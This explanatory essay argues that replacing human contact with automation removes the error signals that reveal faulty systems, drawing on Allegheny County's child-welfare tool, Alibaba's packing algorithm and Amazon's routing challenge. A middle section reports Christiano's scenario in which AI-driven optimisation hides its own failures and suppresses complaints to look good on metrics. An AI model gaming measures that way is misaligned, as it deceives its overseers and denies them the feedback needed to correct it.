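# How replacing human contact with automation removes the feedback that corrects errors

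## How contact with people shows that a system is wrong

Many organisations now use software to make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to refund a payment, remove a post, pay for a treatment or treat a benefit claim as fraud. Any such system gets some cases wrong, and the organisation finds out mostly because customers complain, applicants appeal, or employees see an absurd result and decide not to follow it. Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over these contacts too. When a chatbot answers the complaints or a model replaces the employees who looked at the results, the errors may continue without anyone reporting them to the organisation.

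A phone call about a refund can reveal the cause of a billing error as well as the error itself. Suppose a woman rings her phone company because it has charged her twice for March. The agent asks a few questions and learns that she changed her tariff on the last day of the month, as did a man who rang that morning with the same complaint. The tariff change is therefore a likely cause, which neither customer could have identified. The agent can report it to a supervisor, or perhaps to a friend in the billing department. A refund form on the website could have corrected her bill just as well, but the fault would have remained and affected the next customer.

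The call is an error signal: any event that shows an organisation that a particular decision by its system was wrong. It arises at a human touchpoint, a step where a person (employee, customer or user) sees a case and can react to it.

Amazon gave its service agents a formal power of this kind. An agent who hears repeated complaints about a product's quality can take it off the website. Amazon named the practice after the andon cord, which Toyota workers pull to stop the production line. Marc Onetto, Amazon's former head of operations, said that the practice eliminates tens of thousands of defects a year, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods. The figure is his own and covers only defects that customers reported. Baudin (2014), commenting on Onetto's article *When Toyota met e-commerce*, found the comparison far-fetched, because a factory worker pulls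 the cord on noticing anything wrong during production, whereas Amazon's agent waits for repeated complaints. Several customers therefore have to receive a bad product before Amazon removes it.

### From an error to a correction

Before an error leads to a repair, someone has to notice it and report it, and the report has to reach a person who understands it. That person or a colleague then has to trace the error to the system instead of putting it down to one customer's bad luck, and somebody has to change the system. The path from the noticed error to the change is the correction channel, and it can break at any point.

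Up to the tracing, simple multiplication describes the chain:

known errors = total errors × P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(received) × P(traced)

Each probability applies only to the errors that passed the previous step, so a reporting probability of 0.3 means that people report three in ten of the errors they notice. As an invented example, suppose a system makes 10,000 errors a year and the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. The organisation then puts a chatbot in front of its agents, and the proportion of reports that reach someone who understands them falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

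| | Errors | Noticed | Reported | Received | Traced (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answer | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 1,620 | 810 |
| Chatbot answers | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 540 | 270 |
| Chatbot answers, errors double | 20,000 | 12,000 | 3,600 | 1,080 | 540 |

A dashboard that counts known errors shows a two-thirds improvement, although the system makes exactly as many mistakes as before. If the mistakes doubled, the count would still be a third below its old level of 810, and they would have to triple for it to return to that level. More effort at later stages cannot make up the loss. Even if engineers traced every report that still arrived, they would know of only 540 errors.

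The managers see only the last column. A fall from 810 to 270 could mean that the system makes a third as many errors or that the channel carries a third as many reports, and the managers can't tell which from the count. An organisation that replaces the system and the complaint desk in the same project can't usefully compare the counts from before and after. The first two probabilities are also the hardest to estimate, because an error that nobody noticed or reported leaves no complaint to count.

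The chance of detecting a fault falls most for rare faults. A single traced report can be enough to repair a fault that affects thousands of people, so a big organisation can lose many reports of a common fault and still find it. In the example, any one error has an 8.1% chance of becoming known when people answer and a 2.7% chance when the chatbot does. If errors become known independently of one another, a fault that affects 100 customers will almost certainly produce at least one traced report with people answering, and has about a 94% chance of doing so with the chatbot. For a fault that affects ten customers, the chance drops from 57% to 24%. The assumption of independence is optimistic for the chatbot. Human agents differ, so a customer who gets nowhere with one can ring again and try another. A chatbot with no category for a certain complaint will probably mishandle it every time,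 and then even a common fault can go undetected.

### Wrongful actions and missed cases

A system can make two kinds of error. It can remove, deny, accuse or block when it should not, which is a wrongful action, or false positive. It can also fail to act when it should, which is a missed case, or false negative, such as when a fraudulent advertisement stays up or an insurer pays a forged claim.

A wrongful action affects a particular person, who usually has a reason to protest. But that person may not notice the error, since someone who receives a refusal letter may well assume that the refusal was correct. When a system misses a case it should have caught, such as a forgery, there is often no such person. The forger knows what happened but gains by keeping quiet, and the harm is spread across strangers or comes to light months later.

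Suppose a system wrongly acts in 1,000 cases and wrongly fails to act in another 1,000. If one in five of the wrongful actions becomes known but only one in fifty of the missed cases, the organisation hears of 200 wrongful actions and 20 missed cases. A manager who takes these for a fair sample will conclude that the system is far too strict and loosen it. This distortion is called selection bias, and it arises when the cases people hear about differ from the cases they do not. The bias can also make a system look too lenient. A cardholder who finds a stranger's purchase on the statement will dispute it, while a shopper whose honest payment the bank blocked may simply buy elsewhere. Appeals have the same weakness, because the outcomes of contested decisions only loosely limit what the error rate among uncontested ones could be.

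Which errors go unnoticed therefore depends on which contact an organisation automates. Staff at a complaint desk hear mainly from people whom the system has wronged. An employee who reviews files before decisions take effect sees approvals as well as refusals, and can catch a missed case that no customer would have reported.

### What silence can mean

If nobody complains, customers may be satisfied, or they may have given up or left. In his 1970 book on exit and voice, the economist Albert Hirschman described two active responses open to people whom an organisation is failing. They can leave for a competitor or another employer (exit), or tell the organisation what is wrong (voice). Management sees exit as lost revenue, which is a strong signal but a blunt one, because people who leave seldom give the explanation that voice provides.

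Hirschman took the idea from the Nigerian railways, whose service stayed poor although lorries competed for the same freight. The shippers most likely to complain could switch to lorries, and then had no reason to press for better trains. In his later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had expected voice (complaining) to be less common than exit (leaving) because he assumed customers usually gave up nothing by leaving, unless loyalty held them back, whereas complaining takes time, effort and perhaps money. A company that puts a chatbot between the customer and the agent can make complaining harder without making leaving harder. A benefit claimant with only one agency to apply to cannot leave, so if complaining becomes too hard, the claimant has to put up with the service. A lack of complaints at a benefits office is therefore weaker evidence of satisfaction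 than a lack of complaints at a shop with three competitors in the same street.

Qualtrics reports in *2026 global consumer experience trends revealed* that only three in ten respondents explain why they leave a company, that 30% tell nobody about a bad experience and just switch, and that direct feedback has declined since 2021. Qualtrics sells software for collecting customer feedback, so it stands to gain from concern about these findings. Customers may stay silent partly because complaining takes effort. In a 2025 survey of American consumers, reported by the Tampa Free Press in *Customer Rage Hits Historic Peak As Service Quality Plummets*, 77% had had a problem with a product or service in the past year, and 68% said that complaining had taken high or very high effort.

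The share of US customers who raised an issue directly with a business reached a record 17.5% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15.1% a year earlier, according to the American Customer Satisfaction Index, cited in EMARKETER's *Retailers can't afford complacency as consumer strain tests loyalty*. This rise and the Qualtrics finding can both be true, because Qualtrics asked what people do after a bad experience, while the index counts complainers among all customers. If bad experiences become common enough, the share of customers who complain rises even while each disappointed customer grows less likely to speak up.

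Not every complaint points to a real error. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2026) received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, and said that credit repair businesses and others were misusing the process. Large numbers of unfounded complaints can hide real errors as thoroughly as silence does, because they take up the time of the people who trace errors.

### From the control room to society

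Hirschman wrote about customers, who are outside the organisation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about people inside it, the process plant operators whose job automation had changed from controlling the machinery to watching it. She observed that operators who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for the work, but may be poor at noticing changes in any others. Their noticing is a by-product of the job, and the same people will fail if they are asked only to watch a screen. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working.

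She also saw that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. A controller that compensates for a slow drift keeps the readings normal until the drift is too large to correct, and then the operator has to deal with the whole problem at once. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A similar problem can occur in customer service, where a chatbot that refunds every double charge keeps each customer content while the billing fault can continue for years.

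Bainbridge's controller conceals the drift by accident. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), described how optimisation could produce the same result more systematically. He argued that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and goals that are not, such as actually preventing crime. In his scenario, law enforcement drives complaints down, and in time does so by hiding its own failures and suppressing the complaints. The multiplication above shows why this could happen without malice. A system rewarded for a low count of known errors can reduce the errors or any of the four probabilities, and making it harder to complain often takes less effort than making better decisions. Christiano thought that such a world might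 never reach a clear point at which everyone agreed that it had gone wrong.

He was describing what would happen if alignment failed. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, he said he thought it more likely that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman objected there that the halfway state would not last, because people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose everything else. Who is right depends on whether the tools that hide errors could also find them, and whether anyone would still be able to use them for that.

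Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from single organisations to economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems roughly serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought to function, which gives people influence that nobody planned. A government has much less reason to attend to its citizens if its taxes come from AI profits rather than from their work. Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen the world without it.

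The same is true in a call centre. An employer pays an agent to answer calls and gets fault detection at no extra cost. The budget doesn't list this benefit, so comparing the agent's wage with the price of a chatbot leaves it out.

Kulveit and colleagues reason about the future without measurements, and critics have questioned their premises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI will progress without interruption. But even a crude phone menu can cause the loss of error signals, so that loss doesn't depend on continued progress in AI.

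### Whether records can replace the callers

There are good reasons to expect automation to reveal more errors than human agents do. Human agents forget calls, write very short notes and take what they know with them when they leave. An automated system can keep every message and decision, with the time of each. *Consumers Are Less Forgiving of AI Mistakes Than Human Ones*, CXM's trade report on a study by the software firm Medallia, contrasts falling survey response rates with the data in service conversations, which companies capture in real time. A language model can read all of those conversations, which no team of supervisors could do. If that raised receipt in the worked example to 1.0 and tracing to 0.9, the organisation would know of 1,620 errors, twice as many as its human agents brought to light. A program that searches the accounts for two identical charges in one month could even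 find the double billing before any customer called.

A company can find double billing by searching its own records, and one that relies on callers to find it is doing its job badly. The search works because anyone can describe the error in advance. Nobody can do that for a wrongly refused claim, because the record holds the decision, the reason and the date, and these may look the same whether or not the refusal was correct. The fact that would show whether it was correct is often missing from the record but known to the patient or to the employee who visited the house. The record of a finished chat has the same defect, since customers stop typing both when they get an answer and when they give up.

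Bainbridge had already described a similar problem in control rooms. Managers made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Complete records help when somebody checks them against what happened, by asking the people affected, letting employees read the unusual cases, or auditing a random sample whether or not anyone complained. Each of these checks costs money, which reduces the savings the organisation bought the automation for. Checking with AI costs less, but a model that misread a complaint may well misread it again when it reviews the transcript.

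## Hotline workers who overrode wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare employees kept reading every case after the county gave them a predictive model. For more than two years, the model sometimes showed them wrong scores. Researchers later calculated the scores a working model would have shown, so they could compare them with the employees' decisions.

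Members of the public call the county's hotline to report suspected maltreatment, as do teachers and others who are legally required to report it. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, including bodily injury and sexual abuse. For the rest, which are mostly of neglect, a call worker recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor approves the decision. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the hotline received 15,768 referrals in 2017, and a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes of work.

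The county introduced the model in August 2016 and still uses it, as Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* confirms. It draws on county records such as earlier child-welfare cases, jail bookings and juvenile probation. The first version made two predictions for each child: the chance that a court would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of another referral within two years if it did not. The software converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of the cases, and displayed only the highest:

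displayed score = the highest placement or re-referral score of any child in the referral

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an older child who scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger child who scores 7 and 11. The worker sees 15, the highest of the four scores. The screen did not show which records had produced the score. A placement score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, although a supervisor could still decide against an investigation.

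### Zeros in the database

Some scores were wrong because the live database queries sometimes returned zero where the records held another value, so the calculation could miss a family's earlier contact with child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from the correct inputs. Most were equal or close. Some of the small differences did not come from this fault, because the adults' recorded roles in a case can change after the call.

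The researchers had data from January 2015 to July 2016, before workers had the tool, and from August 2016 to December 2017, when they were using it. They excluded referrals without a score and those where the workers had no choice, which left 11,802 referrals.

Hotline workers sent about 45% of referrals for investigation both before and after the tool arrived, but they chose different ones. Among referrals whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%, so they were paying some attention to the tool. They also used their own judgment. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, they sent almost 60% of referrals for investigation, against about 30% of the others in that range. The investigators, who could not see any score, opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated referrals they received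 and in 15% of the others. Among referrals that should have carried the flag, the share investigated stayed about the same whatever score the screen displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The workers dealt less well with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all flagged referrals for investigation and 57% of those with a mistaken flag. That difference is in the right direction, but it doesn't show how many of the wrongly flagged families they would have investigated without the flag. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) came closer to that comparison in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found signs that a mistaken flag led to more investigations, and that fewer of these ended in services. This would be automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available information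 contradicts it. But there were only 41 such referrals, too few to settle the matter.

The later analysis supported the first for scores that were too low. Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the correct score, the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Their regression coefficients convert to odds of an investigation about 1.7 times as high for underestimated referrals as for correctly scored ones and, among investigated referrals, to odds about 2.8 times as high that the county offered services or reopened a case.

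### Correcting an error without noticing it

Workers could override a wrong score without realising that it was wrong. They had heard the call, which the model had not used, and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Workers reviewed that history before they ran the tool, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2023) by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom helped to build the tool. Many workers had also learned the job before the tool existed and were used to reading the records themselves.

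In the months before the tool, when workers had seen no scores, the share of referrals they investigated at each score level already had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores that Fogliato and colleagues calculated afterwards. A worker who relied on the call and the file and gave the score little weight would therefore have produced much the same pattern of decisions as one who spotted the mistake. The researchers could also partly predict the scoring errors from other features of a case, so families whose scores were too low may have been at greater risk in ways that a worker could hear on the phone. The safest reading is that a low score seldom deterred workers who had other reasons to want an investigation.

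A hotline worker who overrides a risk score can correct a single case alone and without knowing why the score is wrong, for example by sending someone to visit a child whom the model scored too low. Overrides can also reveal a fault in the system, but only if somebody collects them and looks for what they have in common. The same is true when a warehouse packer rejects the recommended box.

A single override is poor evidence of a fault in the tool because workers have many other reasons to override a score. *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) describes research in which call workers disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. The department explained that many of the flagged children its staff chose not to investigate were older and had long histories, but that the current allegation did not feel like abuse or neglect. In such cases,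 an override could be reasonable even if the score was correct.

The figures for displayed scores of 11 to 15 suggest how much an analyst could have learned. Suppose one in ten of these scores was too low (an invented figure). Of 1,000 referrals, workers would send about 60 of the 100 underestimated ones and 270 of the other 900 for investigation. Only 60 of those 330, or 18%, would have a faulty score. But an analyst who compared the model's inputs with the records in those 330 files would find errors almost twice as often as one who picked files at random, and would probably notice the zeros after a few dozen files.

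### How the fault came to light

De-Arteaga and colleagues say only that the fault was discovered some time after the launch, and their later paper credits the county with the discovery. The county confirmed to the Associated Press that the wrong scores had appeared for more than two years, so they continued beyond August 2018. Neither the researchers nor the department says that an analysis of overrides revealed the fault. The researchers analysed the workers' decisions for signs of error after the fault was known, to learn how the workers had coped with it.

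The Allegheny County Department of Human Services did not name this fault in its account of technical lessons, but it admitted that its first quality checks had been too weak. Analysts had to spot strange values by hand. The original design called for about 1,000 variables, many of them nearly identical, each with its own script, and the software stored too few intermediate steps for staff to retrace a calculation. Programmers had also set some variables to draw on database tables that staff fill in only later in a case. A query to a table that is still empty finds nothing, which may explain the zeros, although the department did not make that connection.

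In a survey for the county's evaluators, nearly three-quarters of the workers said they occasionally met a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. When this happened, they told a supervisor, checked the data themselves or contacted technical staff. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises earlier research which found that call workers received little information about the tool and made a "game" of working out together how it behaved. Some of what they noticed led to repairs. The county fixed two problems with missing or duplicate client numbers in November 2016, and it later added a function for reporting surprising scores. The zeros were still appearing almost two years after the November 2016 repairs.

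One reason may be what the county counted as an override. It documented and reviewed cases in which a supervisor went against a mandatory flag. But the fault mostly removed flags that should have been there, and a worker who investigated a family with a displayed score of 12 was not going against any recommendation. The workers' most valuable corrections therefore looked like ordinary decisions. Reviewing the documented overrides could have revealed the fault only through the few referrals with a mistaken flag.

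Disagreement was more effective in exposing poor design. Call workers were often unconvinced by high re-referral scores. Vaithianathan and colleagues suggest this was because some families, such as those in custody disputes, may attract repeated calls about the same issue. The second version, introduced in November 2018, dropped the re-referral prediction and, at the workers' request, took the current allegation into account. Supervisors now had to explain in writing why they went against a high-risk recommendation, so analysts can read the reasons for overrides as well as count them.

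### Whether people can be relied on to catch errors

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks cases like this one are exceptions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to supervise algorithmic decisions, and argues that most evidence shows people do this badly. London police officers judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm would release, and their overrides are harsher for Black defendants. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a laboratory study in which participants had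 to find faulty advice from a previously reliable system, and all of them checked it too little.

Green also argues that requiring a person to make the final decision reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a poor algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who uses the software instead of the managers who bought it. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be safe, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of human oversight works and to win public approval before they use the algorithm.

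He cites the Allegheny study as counterevidence, and it does count against his first argument, at least for scores that were too low, but it does not show that the workers were better judges than the model. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and workers using it for 46.5%. With corrected data from the county, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and the researchers concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. In both analyses, the workers narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, from 17.9 percentage points to 7.1 in the corrected data.

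Green's second argument fits the county fairly well. The department defended the tool partly by saying that its workers were willing to use their own discretion. That discretion protected children, but the fault continued for more than two years, and the workers' good decisions may even have made finding it less urgent. Bainbridge's controller hid a drift in much the same way.

More recent evidence comes from *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar child-protection tool. Teams of workers heard the full account of the call before one of them, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, and a score of 15 meant a 14% chance, but the workers seem to have discussed only the scores, not these probabilities. Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise a 2022 paper by Grimon and Mills on such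 an experiment, which gave workers access to the score at random. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, apparently because it freed workers to concentrate on other aspects of the allegation. This is good evidence that people and a model can work well together, but it doesn't answer Green's point about errors, because the experiment wasn't designed to show workers wrong scores.

### What made the workers' decisions informative

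The Allegheny workers had information that did not come from the model, and they formed a view before they saw its score. Green himself lists asking people for a preliminary decision first among the more promising remedies. The workers also had the authority to disagree, and usually the time. In late 2017, however, when staff were short and calls increased, they began sorting referrals by apparent seriousness before reviewing the records or running the tool. Some families in the least serious pile waited a week or two before the model scored them as high risk, which exposed the workers' error. Their managers did not report the problem, and the department said it was lucky to have noticed.

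Researchers could learn from the decisions because the county had kept the displayed scores and could recalculate the correct ones, and because the investigators never saw either score. An investigator's finding was therefore a separate check on the call worker's judgement, though only for families who received a visit. Call workers rarely learned how cases turned out, so they had little chance to find out when their overrides were mistaken.

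Several of these conditions may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers hired after the tool arrived would read the records as well as those who had worked without it. In 2019 the department was considering ways to make staff agree with the model more often on the highest and lowest scores, which would leave fewer overrides to learn from. It was also considering whether to show the score to those who supervise investigations, which could influence the findings that had shown the overrides to be right.

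## Packers, delivery drivers and returned goods as sources of correction

In Allegheny County, researchers studied the hotline workers' overrides only after the county had found the fault. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, researchers used warehouse workers' overrides to change the algorithm, then tested the change in a randomised experiment.

### Boxes that were too small

Alibaba's software chose a box for each order and specified which items to pack in it and in what sequence. Such algorithms are designed to waste as little space as possible. If the items in an order take up 8 litres, they fill 80% of a 10-litre box but only 57% of a 14-litre one, so the software picks the smaller box. But the items may fit in that box in only one arrangement, and a packer who can't find it has to take everything out and fetch a bigger box.

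Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes the packer had a better solution because they had information missing from the algorithm's data. In other cases, the packer could not follow the instructions exactly or preferred not to. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, explains that this might happen when an order had many items or unusual shapes. The operations researcher Christina Imdahl (2023), summarizing the study in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, reports that about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box and that packing took about 50% longer.

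The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages the workers would probably move to a larger box. Their new algorithm then adjusted the instructions for these packages in advance, typically by prescribing a larger box. For two weeks in August and September 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a summary of the same paper on Northwestern University's website by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022).

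Among targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. (The Northwestern summary gives 30.1% and 24.5%, almost the same drop.) Miller reports that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the time saved is worth more than the extra cardboard.

The time saved seems larger than the drop in switching can explain. If a switch makes packing take 50% longer, then 5.7 fewer switches per hundred packages would reduce the average time by only about 2.5%. This estimate is rough because the 50% may not hold for targeted packages. But some of the remaining saving probably came from orders that workers would otherwise have struggled to fit into the small box. A count of overrides would have missed these bad recommendations because the workers followed them.

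The model learned to predict what packers do, which is not always best. A packer may need a larger box because the database gives the wrong dimensions for a teapot, or because the prescribed arrangement is too fiddly. Using a larger box allows the order to ship in either case, but the wrong dimensions stay in the database. The new algorithm also did not use the switches to boxes that were not larger, although a packer who finds that a coat will fold into a smaller box has found an improvement.

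Recommending a larger box in advance also removes some of the evidence about when packers would override the algorithm. A packer who receives the larger box has no need to switch, so the records don't show whether the smaller one would have been big enough. Under the old algorithm, about 70% of targeted packages went out without a switch to a larger box, so many of the larger boxes recommended by the new algorithm were probably unnecessary. During the experiment, the orders still on the old algorithm showed how often packers would have switched. Alibaba would lose this comparison if it moved every order to the new algorithm, but could keep it by leaving a small random share on the old one.

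### Routes that drivers changed

Amazon gives its delivery drivers routes computed by software, and the drivers frequently change them. Amazon explained in 2021 that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops they can conveniently serve together. Its optimisation models did not capture this knowledge, so Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition to learn from the routes that drivers had actually taken.

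*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 9,184 routes from 2018 in Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Teams received 6,112 routes to train their models, and the organisers kept 3,072 for the test. The average training route had 148 stops and took 8.1 hours, with 3.6 hours spent travelling between stops and 4.5 hours serving them. A planner who minimises driving time is therefore optimising less than half of the driver's day.

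Not every change a driver makes is good, and Amazon labelled each training route as low, medium or high quality based on delivery problems, productivity, customer satisfaction and the driver's experience. All the test routes were high quality. For each one, a team's program received the stops and had to propose an order as close as possible to the driver's.

According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final round. Merchán and colleagues count 45 final submissions. The winners were the mathematicians William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, who describe their method in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). They looked for rules that good routes in the training data followed, such as finishing one of Amazon's planning zones before starting the next. Their program then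 searched for a short route that followed these rules, by repeatedly making small changes and keeping those that helped. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) describes a similar approach, in which a model learns the order of the zones from past routes and an optimiser arranges the stops within each zone.

It is less clear how much of this came from the drivers. Amazon did not release the routes its software had planned, so the teams could not see where drivers had departed from them. Cook and his colleagues suspected that the broad pattern of a route came from Amazon's algorithms and that drivers made only local adjustments. If so, a program could score well largely by imitating Amazon's planner. Learning from a driver's correction requires both the planned route and the driven one, and preferably the driver's reason for the change. Amazon had the plans and could have compared the routes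 itself.

The score also measured only similarity to past routes, and nobody had to drive the proposed routes to find out whether they were quicker or safer. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the challenge for leaving out the cost of the route, one of the industry's main concerns. In its example, the driver's route has a travel time of 177 minutes, and a solver finds a very similar route of 174.5 minutes. One better parking place on the driver's route could easily make up the 2.5-minute difference.

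Researchers still use the data. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) confirms that the drivers' routes differ systematically from the quickest tours, and shows that learned rules predict unseen routes better than a model that learns only weights for travel between pairs of stops. But its model uses only zones and travel times, and the routes are eight years old, so they don't reflect later changes such as the closure of a car park in 2020.

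### When people have to follow the plan

If drivers must follow the planned route, new data will show no deviations, however bad the plan is. Tech Policy Press' *Lessons From Regulating Automated Management* describes a driver who knows the road is blocked and has to decide whether to obey the routing algorithm. A driver who may choose another street leaves a record of a better route, while one who has to obey leaves a record of a late delivery, which could equally be due to traffic, a slow customer or a puncture.

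There is a serious argument for making people obey software, at least for a while, because its developers don't see the bad outcomes that managers quietly prevent. In spring 2019, Amazon told managers at its BFI4 warehouse to rely on software that assigned workers to stations, although they could override it if they saw something go wrong. BloombergQuint's *Inside Amazon's Flagship Fulfillment Center Where Machines Run the Show* quotes the then head of the shipping department, whose team could have done better than the software, as saying that the early message was "to let the train run into the wall" so that the developers could learn from it.

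Amazon has since used the same argument for stricter limits. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider investigation, describes warehouse managers who kept bypassing newer staffing software. According to one internal document, Amazon could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement, and another listed enforcement as the final goal for 2026. Amazon replied that the report's central premise was incorrect. It said it was testing the software in a small number of US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that it would use test results and employee feedback to improve the system.

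Managers overrode the software partly because of what they knew about the work and partly out of self-interest. Some said that it moved workers away from areas that urgently needed them, or ignored differences between employees, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. Others wanted to keep extra people to protect their own area's productivity. Amazon's documents also mention managers who changed time records to hide working hours. Such changes are worse than no feedback, because they put false data into the records that engineers would use to judge the software. Stricter enforcement might reduce these workarounds or encourage more of them.

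A company can test the software without losing the record of people's overrides if it logs the changes they propose and then blocks some of them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this at the online retailer Zalando with 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked some of the changes that employees proposed to prices set by an algorithm, then compared what happened with and without the changes. To limit the commercial risk, they blocked only changes that a model expected to do relatively badly, so the experiment can't show what the employees' best ideas were worth.

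Other companies stop asking people about most decisions. Imdahl describes a study in which planners reviewed orders that software had recommended and rarely changed them. She and her co-authors estimated the probability *q* that a planner would improve a given order. Let *p* be the value of an improvement, *s* the cost when the planner does not improve the order, and *c* the cost of the planner's time. A review is then worth its cost if

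*q* × *p* − (1 − *q*) × *s* − *c* > 0, or *q* > (*s* + *c*) / (*p* + *s*)

With invented values of $100 for *p*, $20 for *s* and $5 for *c*, a planner should see only orders with at least a 21% chance of improvement. In the study, the method automated more than 70% of orders. Planners adjusted 5.9% of the rest, and 47% of those adjustments were improvements.

The formula has no term for what the company learns from an adjustment. If a supplier becomes unreliable and the automated orders start to go wrong, no planner will see them, and the estimate of *q* will stay low. The company would have to send planners some orders below the threshold to detect the problem.

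Robots could take people out of packing. According to *Amazon Automation Plans Could Displace 600,000 Jobs by 2033*, internal documents suggest that Amazon's automation could eliminate up to 600,000 positions, although Amazon says the documents give an incomplete and misleading picture of its plans. Before robots replace packers, they can learn some of what packers know. Perovic, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *HERB*, trained a packing system on human demonstrations, which reflect judgments about stability and the properties of objects that are hard to write down as rules. It packed more efficiently than systems that used only fixed rules, imitation or trial and error, and it worked on a real robot. But demonstrations cover only the objects that people packed at the time. If a manufacturer later switches to thinner glass, a packer may notice on the first day, whereas a robot will need a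 sensor or a report of breakages.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether companies find fewer errors after robots replace packers, or after drivers lose the freedom to change their routes. One experiment, *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, randomly gave food delivery riders either fixed assignments or a choice from a recommended list. It compared delivery times and profit per distance travelled, and found that riders with a choice took longer to deliver, but it did not measure how many of the algorithm's mistakes each arrangement revealed.

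### What a returned kettle can reveal

If nobody in the warehouse notices a mistake in an order, the next person who can is the customer who opens the box. Suppose a customer returns a kettle and selects "defective" on the return form. An employee who unpacks it may find a crack in the side and too little padding, which suggests it was packed badly. If the kettle has a foreign plug, somebody probably put the wrong stock on the shelf or the wrong description on the website. The kettle may also work perfectly, and the customer may have changed their mind or not read the instructions. A return is therefore weak evidence of an error until somebody inspects the item.

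For cheap goods, retailers sometimes refund the customer without asking for the item back. If postage and handling for a cracked kettle cost $9 and the retailer could resell it for $4, letting the customer keep it saves $5. But the retailer never sees the crack, and may go on packing kettles in the same way. It also loses its check on customers who invent a fault to get a free kettle.

The retailer can still ask the customer for a reason code, which is a choice from a fixed list, or for photographs. These recover different parts of what an inspection would find:

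| What happened | Reason code | Photograph | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle cracked because of poor packing | "Damaged" | The crack, and the packing if the customer kept it | The crack, and usually the packing |
| The kettle has a foreign plug | "Defective" or "wrong item" | The plug, if it is in the picture | The plug |
| The heating element cuts out after five minutes | "Defective" | Nothing unusual | The fault, if somebody boils water |
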